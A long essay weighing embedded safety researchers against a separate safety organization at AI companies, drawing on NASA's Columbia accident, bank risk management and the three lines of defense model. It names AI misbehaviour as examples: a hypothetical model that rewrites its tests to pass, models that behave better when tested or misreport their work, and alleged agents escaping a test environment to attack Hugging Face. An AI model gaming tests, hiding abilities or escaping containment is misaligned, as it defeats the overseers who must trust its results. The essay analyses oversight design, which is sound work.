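A made-up example shows why early access matters. A company spends ten weeks post-training a programming model and plans to launch it in week twelve. The model repairs broken programs, and the team rewards each attempt that passes a set of tests. By mistake, someone has put the tests in a folder that the model can edit. Occasionally the model rewrites a test instead of repairing the program, and the scoring software gives it full marks. Training reinforces this behavior, so it becomes more common.

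Suppose the model cheats in one attempt in a thousand at the start and the odds of cheating double each week. After *t* weeks the odds are 2ᵗ/999, so the model cheats in 0.4 percent of attempts after two weeks and about 51 percent after ten. Suppose also that honest attempts pass 60 percent of the time and cheating always passes. The team's progress chart would show a score of 60.2 percent in week two and 80.2 percent in week ten, although the model is no better at programming.

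In week two, an embedded researcher may notice that the tests are in the wrong place, because she works in the same codebase as the people who set up the scoring. She is unlikely to find the fault by reading the model's work, since she would have to read about 750 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one case of cheating. The fix is to move the tests and return to a checkpoint from before the cheating began, which means repeating at most two weeks of training. Hardly anyone on the team will object, since the score falls by only 0.2 points.

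A final reviewer who first sees the model in week ten will find the cheating almost immediately, but by then the options are worse. The company can repeat all ten weeks of training and launch in week 22. Or it can spend about two weeks on corrective training, which penalizes the model whenever the team catches it cheating. This may stop the cheating, or teach the model to cheat in ways the team doesn't catch. With either option, the team loses about 20 points of a score it has been celebrating and may already have promised to customers.

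| | Embedded researcher, week two | Final reviewer, week ten |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheat | 0.4% | 51% |
| Likely way of finding the fault | Reading the scoring code | Reading a few of the model's attempts |
| Training to repeat | Two weeks at most | Ten weeks, or two weeks of corrective training |
| New launch date | Week 14 at the latest | Week 22 after retraining, about week 14 after corrective training |
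| Score the team gives up | 0.2 points | About 20 points |

The launch dates show how a late finding can lead to a bad decision. Corrective training delays the launch about as much as the early fix would have, so a manager who looks mainly at the calendar will prefer it to full retraining, even though it leaves more doubt about the model.

The embedded researcher may also miss the fault. If she catches it with probability *q*, and the company retrains fully whenever only the final reviewer finds it, the company can expect to repeat 2*q* + 10(1 − *q*) weeks of training, compared with ten weeks if it had no embedded researcher. A one-in-four chance of an early catch therefore saves two weeks on average, which would easily cover her salary at most AI companies. But this calculation assumes that someone still reviews the model in week ten. If the company embedded its only reviewer, the fault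 would reach customers three times out of four.

Something similar, though much milder, happened at OpenAI. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers because a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality inadvertently favored metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but it had already started training GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 never had the "Nerdy" personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

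The goblin case supports embedding because it shows that a fault discovered late can affect the next model as well as the current one. But the fault started in post-training, and the people closest to it apparently did not trace it for several releases. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, because goblins are conspicuous. A model that quietly misreports its own work would be much harder to notice. Working close to training helps most when someone there is assigned to look for a particular kind of fault.

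### When safety work improves the product

The main objection to embedding is that safety work inside a capabilities team tends to turn into product work. Critics often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that safety researchers helped to develop. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give answers with high scores. This is useful for safety because people can often recognize good behavior even when nobody can write a formula for it, but it also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and easier to sell.

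Paul Christiano worked on RLHF as a safety researcher from 2017 to 2020. He eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) still defends the work and is not persuaded that it did more harm than good overall. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people to judge its actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. Simple versions of this may fail, because consequences are hard to judge and because a model could behave well until it can do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. He doesn't think every improvement to RLHF counts as progress on alignment, and he wants alignment researchers to work on real alignment problems.

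Christiano also argued that RLHF mattered little commercially at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, because he thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor, GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. A reply doubted that RLHF depended on safety researchers. According to the reply, John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, was already focused on reinforcement learning, and would probably have found RLHF or something as good.

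The disagreement is partly about whether RLHF increased the use of AI enough to outweigh the reduction in harm per use. If total harm is the amount of use multiplied by the average harm per use, a method that halves the harm per use but triples the use increases total harm by half. The $10 billion estimate is a guess about how much RLHF increased use. The reply is that use would have grown anyway, in which case RLHF simply reduced the harm. We can't test this directly, but the reply seems more convincing over several years than over one, since a company with money and a good language model had strong reasons to make it easier to talk to.

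RLHF is weaker evidence against embedding than it looks, because Christiano's group at OpenAI was itself an alignment team. RLHF spread to products because it worked, and a separate reporting line would probably not have stopped it. Entanglement is therefore a problem for much of the safety research done at AI companies, wherever the researchers sit. Ellen agrees, and thinks safety researchers should not work at these companies at all. He also worries that executives can tell employees to do research they never signed up for and fire them if they refuse. His example is a secondhand rumor about safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which he says he could not confirm. The worry is credible without the rumor, and embedding makes reassignment easier, because the manager who reassigns the researcher may also be responsible for meeting a launch date. Ellen also worries that long hours among well-paid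 colleagues will distort researchers' judgment.

A staff member of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, disagreed with Ellen and thought that working at an AI company, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some people. 80,000 Hours had argued that the line between capabilities and safety research is very blurry, that people have often been wrong about which research would help safety, and that much of the work that makes models more useful probably adds no danger. Ellen answered that companies can use similar reasoning to justify going faster, since each can point to a less careful rival.

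A better reply from supporters of embedding is that overlap with the product is often how safety work gets adopted. A change that makes a model both safer and more useful is likely to be kept under deadline pressure without anyone having to defend it, whereas someone has to defend a change that only improves safety every time the team is short of chips or staff. On this view, a safety researcher who wants influence should look for improvements that the product team will also want.

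But the same reply shows where embedding is likely to fail. If the capabilities team would have made an improvement anyway, the embedded researcher is just an extra engineer. If the team would never choose to make it, her manager has little reason to give her time for it. Embedding is most useful between these extremes, for problems that the team would want to fix but would not have looked for. The faulty reward is one such problem, since customers don't want a programming tool that rewrites their tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a safety test is a harder case. Customers may never notice this behavior, and fixing it takes time and chips from work they would notice, so a manager with a launch in two weeks has good reason to leave the fix for the next model.

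## The case for a separate safety organization

A manager with a launch in two weeks may be careful and honest, but her company judges her mainly on whether the model ships and how well it does. If she also decides whether the model is safe enough to ship, she is judging her own work, and deciding not to ship will count against her. Supporters of a separate safety organization think nobody should be in that position. They also think that safety researchers' careers shouldn't depend on the people they check, that long-term research needs protection from launch deadlines, and that a company is easier to hold to account if one named unit is responsible for safety.

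### Who should judge a launch

The conflict of interest can lead even an honest launch manager to release a model too early. Suppose a month's delay would cost the company $10 million and a serious fault in the released model would cost it $500 million. If *p* is the chance of such a fault, the company should delay whenever *p* × 500 is greater than 10, or *p* is above 2 percent. But a delay is certain, everyone notices it, and it happens on the manager's watch, while a fault may never appear, or may appear after she has moved to another project. If she therefore gives delay three times as much weight as the company does, she will delay only when *p* is above 3 × 10/500, or 6 percent. She will launch a model with a 4 percent chance of a serious fault, although the company would be better off waiting, and she will sincerely believe that she considered both sides.

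The head of a separate safety organization has the opposite problem. If she gives delay only a quarter of the weight the company does, her cut-off is 0.5 percent, and she will try to stop a model with a 1 percent chance of a fault even though the company should release it. Supporters of embedding can argue that since someone must eventually weigh speed against safety, it should be a person who feels the consequences of both delay and faults. On that view, Mia Glaese's combined research and safety job at OpenAI is an advantage.

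Separation doesn't produce good decisions on its own. It only ensures that different people argue for safety and for launching, and that someone above them hears the disagreement. If one executive holds both jobs, she can settle the matter inside her own organization, and the chief executive and the board may never learn that there was a dispute. Combining the jobs could work if the company judged her as heavily on faults as on launches. But launches are frequent and serious faults are rare, so in most years she would have a long record on launches and almost none on faults.

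Neither cut-off includes harm to people outside the company. If the fault would also cost the public $2 billion, delay is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.4 percent (10/2,500). Safety staff may be more likely than their colleagues to think about those people, but making the company pay for the harm takes courts or regulators, whoever the staff report to.

California has asked a court to do something like this. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before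 the attack that its agents had escaped their testing environment. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

These are allegations, and they fit the conflict-of-interest argument only loosely. The weeks in question came before the July reorganization had taken full effect, when OpenAI still had Johannes Heidecke as head of safety and a Preparedness team with its own leader. If the state is right, those posts did not prevent the failure.

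### Safety staff on the shuttle program's payroll

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

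Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket. The review before the next launch only restated earlier assessments of foam loss, and the manager who chaired Columbia's mission management team later called its reasoning "lousy" in an email.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of the damage from the foam that had struck it. Managers refused, so the team had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without images that could have shown it. Engineers estimated the damage with a model designed for objects about 400 times smaller than the foam. The team's briefing took 40 minutes, but the mission management team later spent only three minutes on the subject. Safety staff belonged to the groups that discussed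 the foam, including the mission management team, and the accident board found that they were "largely silent".

The board attributed much of this silence to money and authority. The shuttle program bought safety services from NASA's field centers, so its budget affected how much checking it received. This meant that programs "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". At the Johnson Space Center, one official represented the center, the program and headquarters on shuttle safety. Before each launch, this official led a supposedly independent safety review for headquarters that covered the official's own activities. At the Kennedy Space Center, NASA had embedded the quality inspectors in the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight. The board thought this made them more dependent on the program and more likely to become too "familiar" with it.

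The board also said that safety staff had no means of doing detailed analysis themselves, so in meetings they could only approve the program's engineering or try to win an argument against people who almost always had more information. Separate pay would have removed one reason to keep quiet, but it wouldn't have given them the analysis they needed to challenge the engineering.

Supporters of embedding can also point out that the people who did raise the alarm were engineers close to the work. Some at the Johnson and Langley centers wrote worried emails about the foam, but the emails never reached the mission management team. The Debris Assessment Team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, also kept his concerns within local channels. These engineers understood the danger better than the safety staff did, but they lacked a way to reach the decision-makers and enough rank to make them listen.

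### Seventeen years of advice

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 explosion of the shuttle Challenger, had recommended independence before the accident board did. It advised NASA to create a safety office with direct authority across the agency and no ties to the programs. NASA created the office that July, but its head had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency, and programs and field centers continued to pay for that work.

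In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety offices at NASA's centers got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. It recommended funding them centrally, but NASA did not. In 1999 a team NASA had set up after several close calls found that the safety organization was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed that each shuttle launch require three "keys", one each held by NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body.

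NASA had a designated safety office, whose head signed the certificate of flight readiness, for most of the period between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. An AI company can repeat this mistake if it appoints a head of safety without changing who controls the budget and makes the decisions.

### What the accident board meant by independence

The board made two main structural recommendations. NASA should create an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would own the shuttle's technical requirements, and it should give its headquarters safety office control of the shuttle program's safety staff.

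| | Before the accident | What the board recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Safety staff depended largely on the shuttle program for money | Headquarters pays for the technical authority directly, and the safety office has its own resources |
| Reporting line | The headquarters safety office set policy and gave advice but did not run safety work in the program | The headquarters safety office has direct authority over all the program's safety staff |
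| Decision rights | The program controlled its technical requirements and the waivers to them | The technical authority sets the standards, alone grants waivers, decides what counts as an anomaly, and independently verifies that a shuttle is ready |
| Schedule and cost | The program answered for schedule, cost and safety together | The technical authority has no responsibility for schedule or cost |

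A waiver allows a shuttle to fly even though some part does not meet a requirement. The shuttle program's list of hazards included 4,222 in the most serious category, where a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of these had waivers. More than 36 percent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The power to grant exceptions can matter more than the power to write the rules, because a program that can excuse itself from a standard doesn't need to argue against it. Board member Stephen Turcotte made the same point when he said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

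The board took its models from organizations with good records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch, had helped keep their failure rate at 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Air Force and commercial launches may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and customers' tolerance for risk. The board also chose its examples partly because they had succeeded. To estimate the effect of independence, it would have needed to include organizations that had accidents despite having independent safety authorities.

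The board's findings don't all favor separation either. In one, it criticizes NASA because system safety engineering, the analysis of how a whole vehicle might fail, was "separated from mainstream engineering" and too weak to affect the design. The board also noted approvingly that in the Navy's nuclear program, the engineers who owned the requirements were responsible for safety, and headquarters staff regularly rotated into the field. It wanted safety experts to have independent money, rank and the right to decide, but also to be familiar with the engineering. According to the executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the report "does not provide a detailed organizational prescription".

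NASA created independent engineering capacity before the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005, according to BTW Media. An outside group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 pre-flight recommendations. Discovery then shed a large piece of foam from another part of the tank, and NASA paused flights again. The foam loss shows that reorganizing the people who judge a risk doesn't remove the risk, though a single flight can't show whether the new structure was better. Researchers later used a simulation to study how the technical authority might weaken over time.

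### Research that loses to the next launch

Long-term alignment research may take years to produce anything useful, so in any given month it is less urgent than a launch. A reasonable manager can postpone it every time and never finish it. If a project needs eight uninterrupted quarters, and each quarter has a 30 percent chance that a launch will take its staff, the chance that it gets all eight is 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent. Even a manager who sincerely supports the research will probably interrupt it.

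NASA had a similar experience with safety equipment. In March 2000 it presented Congress with a plan to keep the shuttle flying safely until 2012 and beyond, through upgrades that included better landing tires, cockpit electronics and engine monitoring. It later rejected or postponed all but a few of them. The accident board noted that NASA had accepted the upgrades only as long as they were financially feasible.

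David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until September 2026 and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches, described something similar there. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that his essay for The Atlantic criticized a culture of "perpetual sprints" and of finding problems after release, which he said "guarantees periodic failures". But he was writing about the whole company, including its separate safety teams, and it isn't obvious that a different reporting line would have slowed the sprints.

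The main objection to the research argument is that the executives who grant a separate budget can also withdraw it. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team ten months into a planned four years, so separation probably protected that team's research little better than putting it under a launch manager would have.

The Navy's nuclear program protects its long-term work by keeping its director in place for at least eight years, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness team had at least three heads in under three years. A fixed term makes it harder to replace the person who defends a budget. That might help long-term alignment research as much as moving it elsewhere in the company, and a company could do both. But a director with a bad research plan would be just as hard to replace.

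### A unit that outsiders can question

A board member or regulator who wants to know whether a model is safe needs someone who can answer for the whole model. If a company divides safety among several teams, each can answer honestly for its own part while nobody has considered the whole. The accident board found this problem at NASA, where no person or office in the shuttle program was responsible for a combined assessment of its risks.

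The Next Web made the same criticism of OpenAI in August 2026, reporting that no single team now had the whole picture of catastrophic risk. It argued that under the earlier arrangement, regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could blame a named team for a bad decision. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team, and the research leaders report to Saachi Jain, whom outsiders can at least question.

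Companies in other industries often divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defense. The operating teams are the first line and manage the risks of their own work. An independent risk function is the second line, which sets limits and challenges the operating teams. Internal audit is the third line and checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. In an AI company, embedded safety staff belong to the first line because they report to the managers who build the AI model. Under this framework, the company still needs other people in the second line, however good its embedded staff are, and an executive in charge of both research and safety is running both of the first two lines.

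Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal auditors could tell a company's board whether its risk management works, which is useful because dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) treats internal audit as the third line of defense and adds that it should be highly independent of management and report directly to the governing body. Most large technology companies have internal auditors who neglect the risks that AI poses to society, while medium-sized research labs usually have no internal audit team at all.

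This argument supports a small independent team, but it doesn't prove that all safety researchers should work separately. An auditor doesn't need to be able to run evaluations herself to check whether evaluators followed their plan and whether managers answered their findings. Schuett also warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on its staff's ability to spot practices that don't work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns of leaks if auditors share sensitive technical material beyond existing security limits, and leaves open how best to divide the work among auditors, outside evaluators, internal safety teams and the board.

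Companies have started to accept parts of this arrangement. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment.

The counterargument is that a named safety unit can give everyone else an excuse to leave safety to it. The Next Web points out that a central risk team can become "the place where warnings go to be filed rather than acted on", and that many security organizations have moved specialists closer to engineering for this reason. NASA's safety office shows that a separate unit can fail in this way. A named unit is useful to a board or regulator only if they regularly question it and its head can answer without approval from the people she is criticizing.

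### Risk managers at American banks

Columbia is one case, and investigators knew how it ended. Research on banks can compare many companies. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected features such as whether the company had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was compared with other executives, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. An AI company makes similar choices about its safety staff.

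Companies with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk during it, which is the risk of rare but very large losses. They also had fewer loans that borrowers had stopped repaying, and their profits and share prices held up better. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli found that a higher score in one period went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next, all else equal.

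Because the scores came before the crisis, the companies can't have earned them by strengthening risk management in response to their losses. But a common cause could still explain both the scores and how the companies fared. A cautious chief executive might hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid bad mortgages, and her bank would then have come through the crisis well even if the risk officer had done nothing. Statistical controls help only with differences that researchers can measure, and caution is hard to measure. The score also combines strength with independence, so we can't tell from the study whether a well-paid risk officer who reported to the head of lending would have done as well.

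A new legal requirement offers a better test because it applies to reckless companies too. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, set out to use the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the crisis. The act requires bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board-level risk committee, with further requirements above $50 billion. Researchers can compare companies above and below these thresholds, or before and after the rule. Ellul and Yerramilli instead compared companies that had chosen their own arrangements. Their result fits the theory that independent risk managers prevent large losses, but it doesn't show how much safer an AI company would become by appointing one.

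### How far the analogies reach

Banks have decades of records of unpaid loans, and NASA kept a list of 5,396 hazards that could affect the shuttle. Nobody can write a comparable list for a new AI model, because developers often don't know what it can do until they test it. An independent technical authority for AI would therefore own few well-founded requirements. If its head said that a model had crossed a danger threshold, the launch manager could reply, often correctly, that the threshold was a guess.

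Supporters of a separate organization can reply that the shuttle's risks only seemed well understood. NASA knew the physics and had listed the risks, yet it treated foam loss as a maintenance problem for 22 years. The Columbia accident board criticized it for regarding the shuttle as operational when it was still experimental. Bankers before 2008 also had plenty of data and misjudged their mortgages. The less anyone knows about a risk, the more the decision depends on personal judgment, and the more it matters whether the person judging has a launch date to meet. I find this a persuasive reason for independent judges, but it doesn't settle what standard they should apply. The board wanted operations to be proved safe before they went ahead. Applied literally to frontier AI, that rule would stop almost every release, so an AI company needs a weaker standard, and nobody has agreed on one.

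The other difference is that AI overseers have to invent their methods. An inspector at NASA could check a part against a specification, but an evaluator at an AI company may first have to work out how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. That is a research problem, and solving it requires skilled colleagues and access to the newest models. A unit that only checks other people's work may struggle to recruit researchers with those skills.

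The example of the Aerospace Corporation suggests that independent overseers can also do original technical work. It had its own laboratories and 2,200 technical staff, 29 percent with doctorates, and it followed each rocket from design until after the flight. But it was the equivalent of a $500 million enterprise, so an AI company that wanted the same would have to fund an organization far larger than the safety teams whose sizes are public. Robinson wants AI companies to borrow expertise from industries such as nuclear power and aviation while also developing new science for AI. Those tasks require different skills, and one unit may not be good at both.

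Overseers who invent their own methods also gain a conflict of interest. A researcher who spent two years developing a test for deception has a reason to believe that it works, much as the capabilities team has a reason to believe in its model. Separating her from that team doesn't help, so someone else has to check the test, such as an internal auditor or an assessor from another organization.

Finally, the accident board could recommend that NASA headquarters pay for the technical authority because headquarters oversaw the shuttle program and had other work. Even so, schedule pressure reached the program from outside, including the construction of the International Space Station. At an AI company, the equivalent of headquarters is the chief executive, whose success usually depends on the same launches as the research teams' does. For the safety organization to be independent of those launches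 too, the company's board of directors would have to set its budget and appoint its head, and the board would need enough members who don't work for the chief executive.

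## The case for having both

Supporters of having both structures think overseers need to be close to the work and independent of the people who do it, and that a single group rarely stays both. If the board of directors set a safety organization's budget and appointed its head, the organization would be about as independent as a unit inside a company can be, but it could still know very little about the work it oversees. Embedded staff know the work but depend on the people who run it.

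Having both embedded safety researchers and a separate safety organization is expensive because the company pays for two groups. The company also has to keep them talking to each other and put up with their disagreements.

### Woods's four requirements

After the Columbia accident, congressional staff checking NASA's reforms asked David Woods how to design a safety organization. Woods, an Ohio State University professor who had advised the accident board, admits in *How to design a safety organization*, a chapter of the 2006 book *Resilience Engineering*, that the question caught him off guard. He had developed resilience engineering, the study of how organizations adapt before trouble becomes an accident, partly in response to NASA's failures, according to Ohio State University's *Woods, David*. But he had not yet worked out what a safety office based on it would look like.

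His answer was that a safety organization has to be independent, involved, informed and informative. An independent organization can challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk, and its money and leaders come from outside the normal chain of command. An involved one takes part in everyday decisions, such as granting waivers or defining what counts as an anomaly. To be informed, it has to find out for itself how people do the work, which may differ from the written procedures. To be informative, it has to turn that knowledge into advice on what to change. At an AI company, it might tell the head of research which of five training teams most needs better monitoring, and why.

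Woods then points out that the four requirements conflict. When a group keeps challenging senior managers with unwelcome news, they may leave it out of the meetings where it would learn something. He describes safety offices that managers keep at a distance and occupy with counting things that don't matter. Even a place in top-level meetings can cut a safety office off from the people doing the work. But a group that is too involved may help make the decisions it should be questioning.

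Woods calls a related problem "cold water and an empty gun". A safety office pours cold water when its questions hold up production, and its gun is empty when it can't help the delayed teams that ask for help. Suppose a safety organization tells a programming team that the team's model cheats on tests. If the team asks for a scoring rule that doesn't reward cheating, and nobody in the safety organization can write one, the team will probably not ask again. He therefore wants safety offices to control a significant budget and spend it on helping the operating teams as well as checking them.

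He also expects their influence to fade. A safety office can be bold just after a failure, but as people forget it, production pressure takes over again. A company most needs extra spending on safety when it is busiest, which is also when it can least afford it.

Woods compares the safety margin to a fishery where each boat takes a reasonable catch but the fleet as a whole still depletes the fish. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage such shared resources, found that a single authority often did worse than several overlapping ones. Woods uses this to support safety offices that overlap with the normal hierarchy instead of commanding it. The comparison is suggestive, but a company may not know how much safety margin it has left, whereas fishers can count their catch. The chapter gives no detailed example of an organization that met all four requirements.

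Woods asks for one "quasi-independent" group, so his argument doesn't directly support having two. Supporters of both structures would say that dividing his four requirements between two groups is easier than finding people who can meet them all. Embedded staff can be involved and informed, and a separate organization can be independent. But the separate organization's advice will be worth hearing only if the embedded staff tell it what they know, so communication between the groups matters as much as having both.

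### Spacecraft, power lines and private banking

In *Managing Risks* (Harvard Business Review, 2012), Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes distinguish three ways to oversee the risks a company deliberately takes to pursue its strategy. They think the right choice depends largely on the company's circumstances, including how quickly its risks change.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's robotic missions, has independent experts review the risks of its projects. The projects are long and expensive, but the laws of nature don't change, so a risk review board needs to meet only once or twice a year. Board members challenge the engineers' designs, and one member told Kaplan and Mikes, "We tear each other apart". The board also sets how much time and money each project must hold in reserve. A small extension of an earlier mission needs a reserve of 10 to 20 percent, and a component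 that has never worked on Earth may need 50 to 75 percent. JPL has postponed or canceled projects that couldn't cover their reserves.

Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, uses facilitators because its risks build up slowly from many small decisions, and no central team could understand them all. The chief risk officer, John Fraser, runs dozens of workshops a year in which employees anonymously rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact, likelihood and the strength of existing controls. They discuss the ratings and name an owner for each major risk. The company then directs much of its investment to the projects that reduce risk most efficiently, so managers have a reason to report risks instead of hiding them.

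JP Morgan Private Bank has used embedded experts since 2007, because a single trade can change a bank's risks within a day. Its risk managers sit with the portfolio managers and ask what would happen to the investments in a crisis. One risk manager, Gregoriy Zhikarev, said that when he shows portfolio managers that three proposed trades all add to the same risk, nine times out of ten they say that isn't what they want. He and the portfolio managers then redesign the trades together.

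An AI company resembles both JPL and the bank. A training run can change from one day to the next, so it needs someone on the spot. But each new frontier model is also a large, expensive project with untested parts, so it needs a review by people who didn't build it. JPL's reserves would be easy to copy. If a company plans twelve weeks to train and test a model, a 10 percent reserve for a minor update would add about a week, and a 50 percent reserve for a new training method would add six. Nobody would then have to ask for more testing time just before launch, because the schedule would already include it. Hydro One's anonymous voting would be even easier to adopt, and it might bring out worries that embedded researchers don't want to raise in front of their managers.

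### Going native

Kaplan and Mikes warn that the main danger of embedding risk managers is that they "go native", becoming "deal makers rather than deal questioners". An overseer goes native when she gradually adopts the outlook of the people she oversees, which can happen without bribes or threats. A safety researcher on a post-training team hears the team's reasons for every shortcut and few arguments against them. She shares the team's bonuses and setbacks. After a year she can predict how colleagues will answer her objections, so she stops making them. She may believe she has become more realistic, and sometimes she will be right, so it is hard to tell going native from learning. Studies of inspectors and reporters give some idea of how often overseers go native.

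In Kaplan and Mikes's view, preventing it is the job of the senior risk officer and ultimately of the chief executive. Events at JP Morgan soon showed how hard that job is. In May 2012, as the article was appearing, the bank announced a trading loss of about $2 billion. According to Fortune's *Jamie Dimon failed Crisis Management 101* (2012), its chief executive had said that better risk controls helped set the bank apart from its rivals.

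The loss came from the chief investment office, not the private bank, so it doesn't prove that embedding failed. It does show that a good arrangement in one unit may tell us little about the rest of a company. The evidence for the private bank's arrangement is also thin, because Kaplan and Mikes rely on what its staff told them and don't compare its losses with those of a bank that kept its risk managers separate.

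### Dual reporting and rotation

JP Morgan Private Bank relied mainly on dual reporting to keep its risk managers from adopting the views of the executives they sat with. The risk managers answered both to those executives and to a central, independent risk function. At an AI company, a safety researcher on the post-training team could take her daily tasks from that team's manager while the safety organization decided her pay and promotion.

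Dual reporting has drawbacks, and most of them fall on the researcher. She goes to two sets of meetings, and when her managers disagree, she has to disappoint one of them. If both have an equal say in her promotion, the manager who sees her every day will probably have more influence than the one who sees her once a fortnight. Giving the safety organization sole control of her pay solves that problem, but the organization then has to judge work it rarely sees. Her teammates may also come to think of her as an informant. If they stop talking freely in front of her, the company loses much of what it hoped to gain by embedding her.

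Under rotation, a safety researcher spends a fixed period with a capabilities team and then returns to the safety organization, much as headquarters staff in the Navy's nuclear program rotate into the field. She has less time to adopt the team's outlook, and she has a reason to keep the respect of the colleagues she will return to. If she needs three months to learn the team's code and habits, that takes up a quarter of a one-year posting but only an eighth of a two-year one. The longer posting leaves more of her time for useful work but gives her twice as long to adopt the team's outlook. The team also has to train a newcomer each time, and may stop giving important work to someone who will soon leave. A sensible company would at least schedule rotations between models, so that nobody hands over a training run halfway through.

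Dual reporting changes whom the researcher depends on, and rotation limits how long she stays. Neither gives her the power to stop anything.

### Three lines of defense in an AI company

The three lines of defense model is a formal version of having both, with an independent risk function and internal auditors behind the operating teams. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent said their organizations used the model, as did 88 percent of chief audit executives in a 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Schuett, who cites both surveys in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found no sign in 2022 that the big technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted it.

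He suggests that research leads, or the managers of individual AI products at larger companies, be responsible for the risks of their own projects. An executive such as the chief scientist would have ultimate responsibility. A chief risk officer would lead the risk function, which would include the legal and compliance staff. An independent ethics board could share the internal auditors' work.

Schuett would arguably not give the risk function's job to existing technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, because their members rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. By that standard, a company could employ hundreds of safety researchers and still have no risk function. If he is right, merging or dissolving a safety research team may matter less for oversight than the headlines suggest, and the lack of a risk function matters more.

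The risk function in the three lines model doesn't have a veto, either. It advises, monitors and challenges, and Schuett counts lawyers as part of it only if they have no power to decide. People who want a separate safety organization to be able to block launches are therefore asking for more than the model provides.

Schuett also lists criticisms of the model, several of which come up in the argument about embedding. Even in a nominally independent function, risk staff can be so close to the people making profits that they adopt their attitudes. They may lack the skills to challenge the operating teams, or may not realize that they see only what those teams choose to show them. Two historians of the model, Davies and Zhivitskaya, quote the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is."

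Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The nearest thing was a survey of 37 chief audit executives at German multinationals, which found that managers of audited units thought their risks had fallen more than managers of other units did. The survey was small, measured perceptions, and covered only internal audit. The model also failed to prevent past scandals, though companies may have applied it badly. Its popularity is weak evidence that it works, because companies tend to copy each other and regulators began recommending it after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

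### What a second group adds

Nobody has measured the benefit of a second group, but we can work out what would have to be true for one to be worth having. Suppose a training run contains a serious hazard. The company stops it only if somebody notices the hazard, that person reports it to an executive who can act, and the executive acts. The chance of stopping the hazard is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened.

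The numbers below are illustrative, chosen to reflect each side's claims. Embedded staff notice 80 percent of hazards but report half of those. A separate team notices 40 percent and reports 90 percent of those. The executive acts on half of the hazards reported to her.

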